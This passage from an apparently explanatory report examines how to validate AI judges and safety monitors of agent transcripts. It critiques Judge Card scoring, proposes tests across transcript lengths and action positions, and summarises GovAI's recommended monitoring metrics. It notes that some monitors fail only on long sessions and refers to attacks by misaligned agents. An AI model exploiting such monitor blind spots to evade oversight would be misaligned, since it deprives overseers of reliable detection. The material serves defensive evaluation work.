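| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | Unreliable or Fragile | 29% | 2.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash has a range of scores because the result depends on whether unreadable answers count as flips. GPT-5.4-mini, which has the best score, changed the most verdicts when the researchers added metadata, and Gemini 3 Flash, which has the worst, changed the fewest. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's changes are noise, but the score still doesn't reliably show how a judge handles harmless context.

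U has the most influence on the score and is its weakest part. It measures what share of the flips fall on clear transcripts, so it doesn't depend on how many flips there are. In the full ASSEBench sample, half of the transcripts were clear and three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent. A judge that ignored the rewording and only changed a few verdicts at random would therefore have a U of about 30%. Even with perfect results for E and D, it would score only 0.55, which counts as "Fragile". D has a similar problem, because a judge that changed only one verdict under the lenient policy, in the right direction, would get a perfect D.

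Weng and colleagues say that the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and that nobody has tested them against real consequences. They publish the separate results so that readers can choose other weights. With 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, GPT-5.6-sol would score 0.85 and move from "Fragile" to "Robust". The researchers chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result in their study would come out near zero.

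The separate results on a Judge Card are therefore more useful than the score. For judges that read long transcripts, the card would also need miss and false alarm rates at several lengths, which the current version doesn't include.

### What a sound validation would include

An operator should test a monitor on transcripts as long as those its agents produce, including the longest ones. Testing at the average length isn't enough, because some monitors fail only on long sessions. The tests should place each harmful action near the start, in the middle and near the end, and run the monitor as often as it runs in practice.

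Every harmful transcript also needs a safe counterpart of the same length, in which the agent does something similar but permitted. Showing that false alarms are rare takes many more safe transcripts. If a monitor flags none of 3,000, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

Measuring noise requires repeated runs on identical input, but these can't replace a varied set of transcripts. Sixty different harmful transcripts, each judged once, give a better estimate of the detection rate than 20 judged three times, because verdicts on the same transcript tend to agree. Operators should report results separately for each monitor, length and position, and count refusals and unreadable answers as separate categories.

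The test should also cover everything that happens after the monitor raises an alarm. GovAI recommends that companies report four things:

1. the share of agents' output that they monitor, for each type of use
2. the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer
3. the share of those that the reviewer escalates
4. the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that companies make their test attacks similar to what a real misaligned agent might do, because otherwise the second and third figures aren't informative. The list doesn't mention transcript length, but the second figure would be much more useful if companies broke it down by length.

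A thorough test of this kind is expensive. Testing 100 harmful transcripts and their safe counterparts at four lengths and three positions requires 2,400 verdicts. If the transcripts average 300,000 tokens each, the monitor reads 720 million tokens before any repeats. Operators would also need to rerun at least part of the test whenever they change the monitor, its prompt or the agents it watches.
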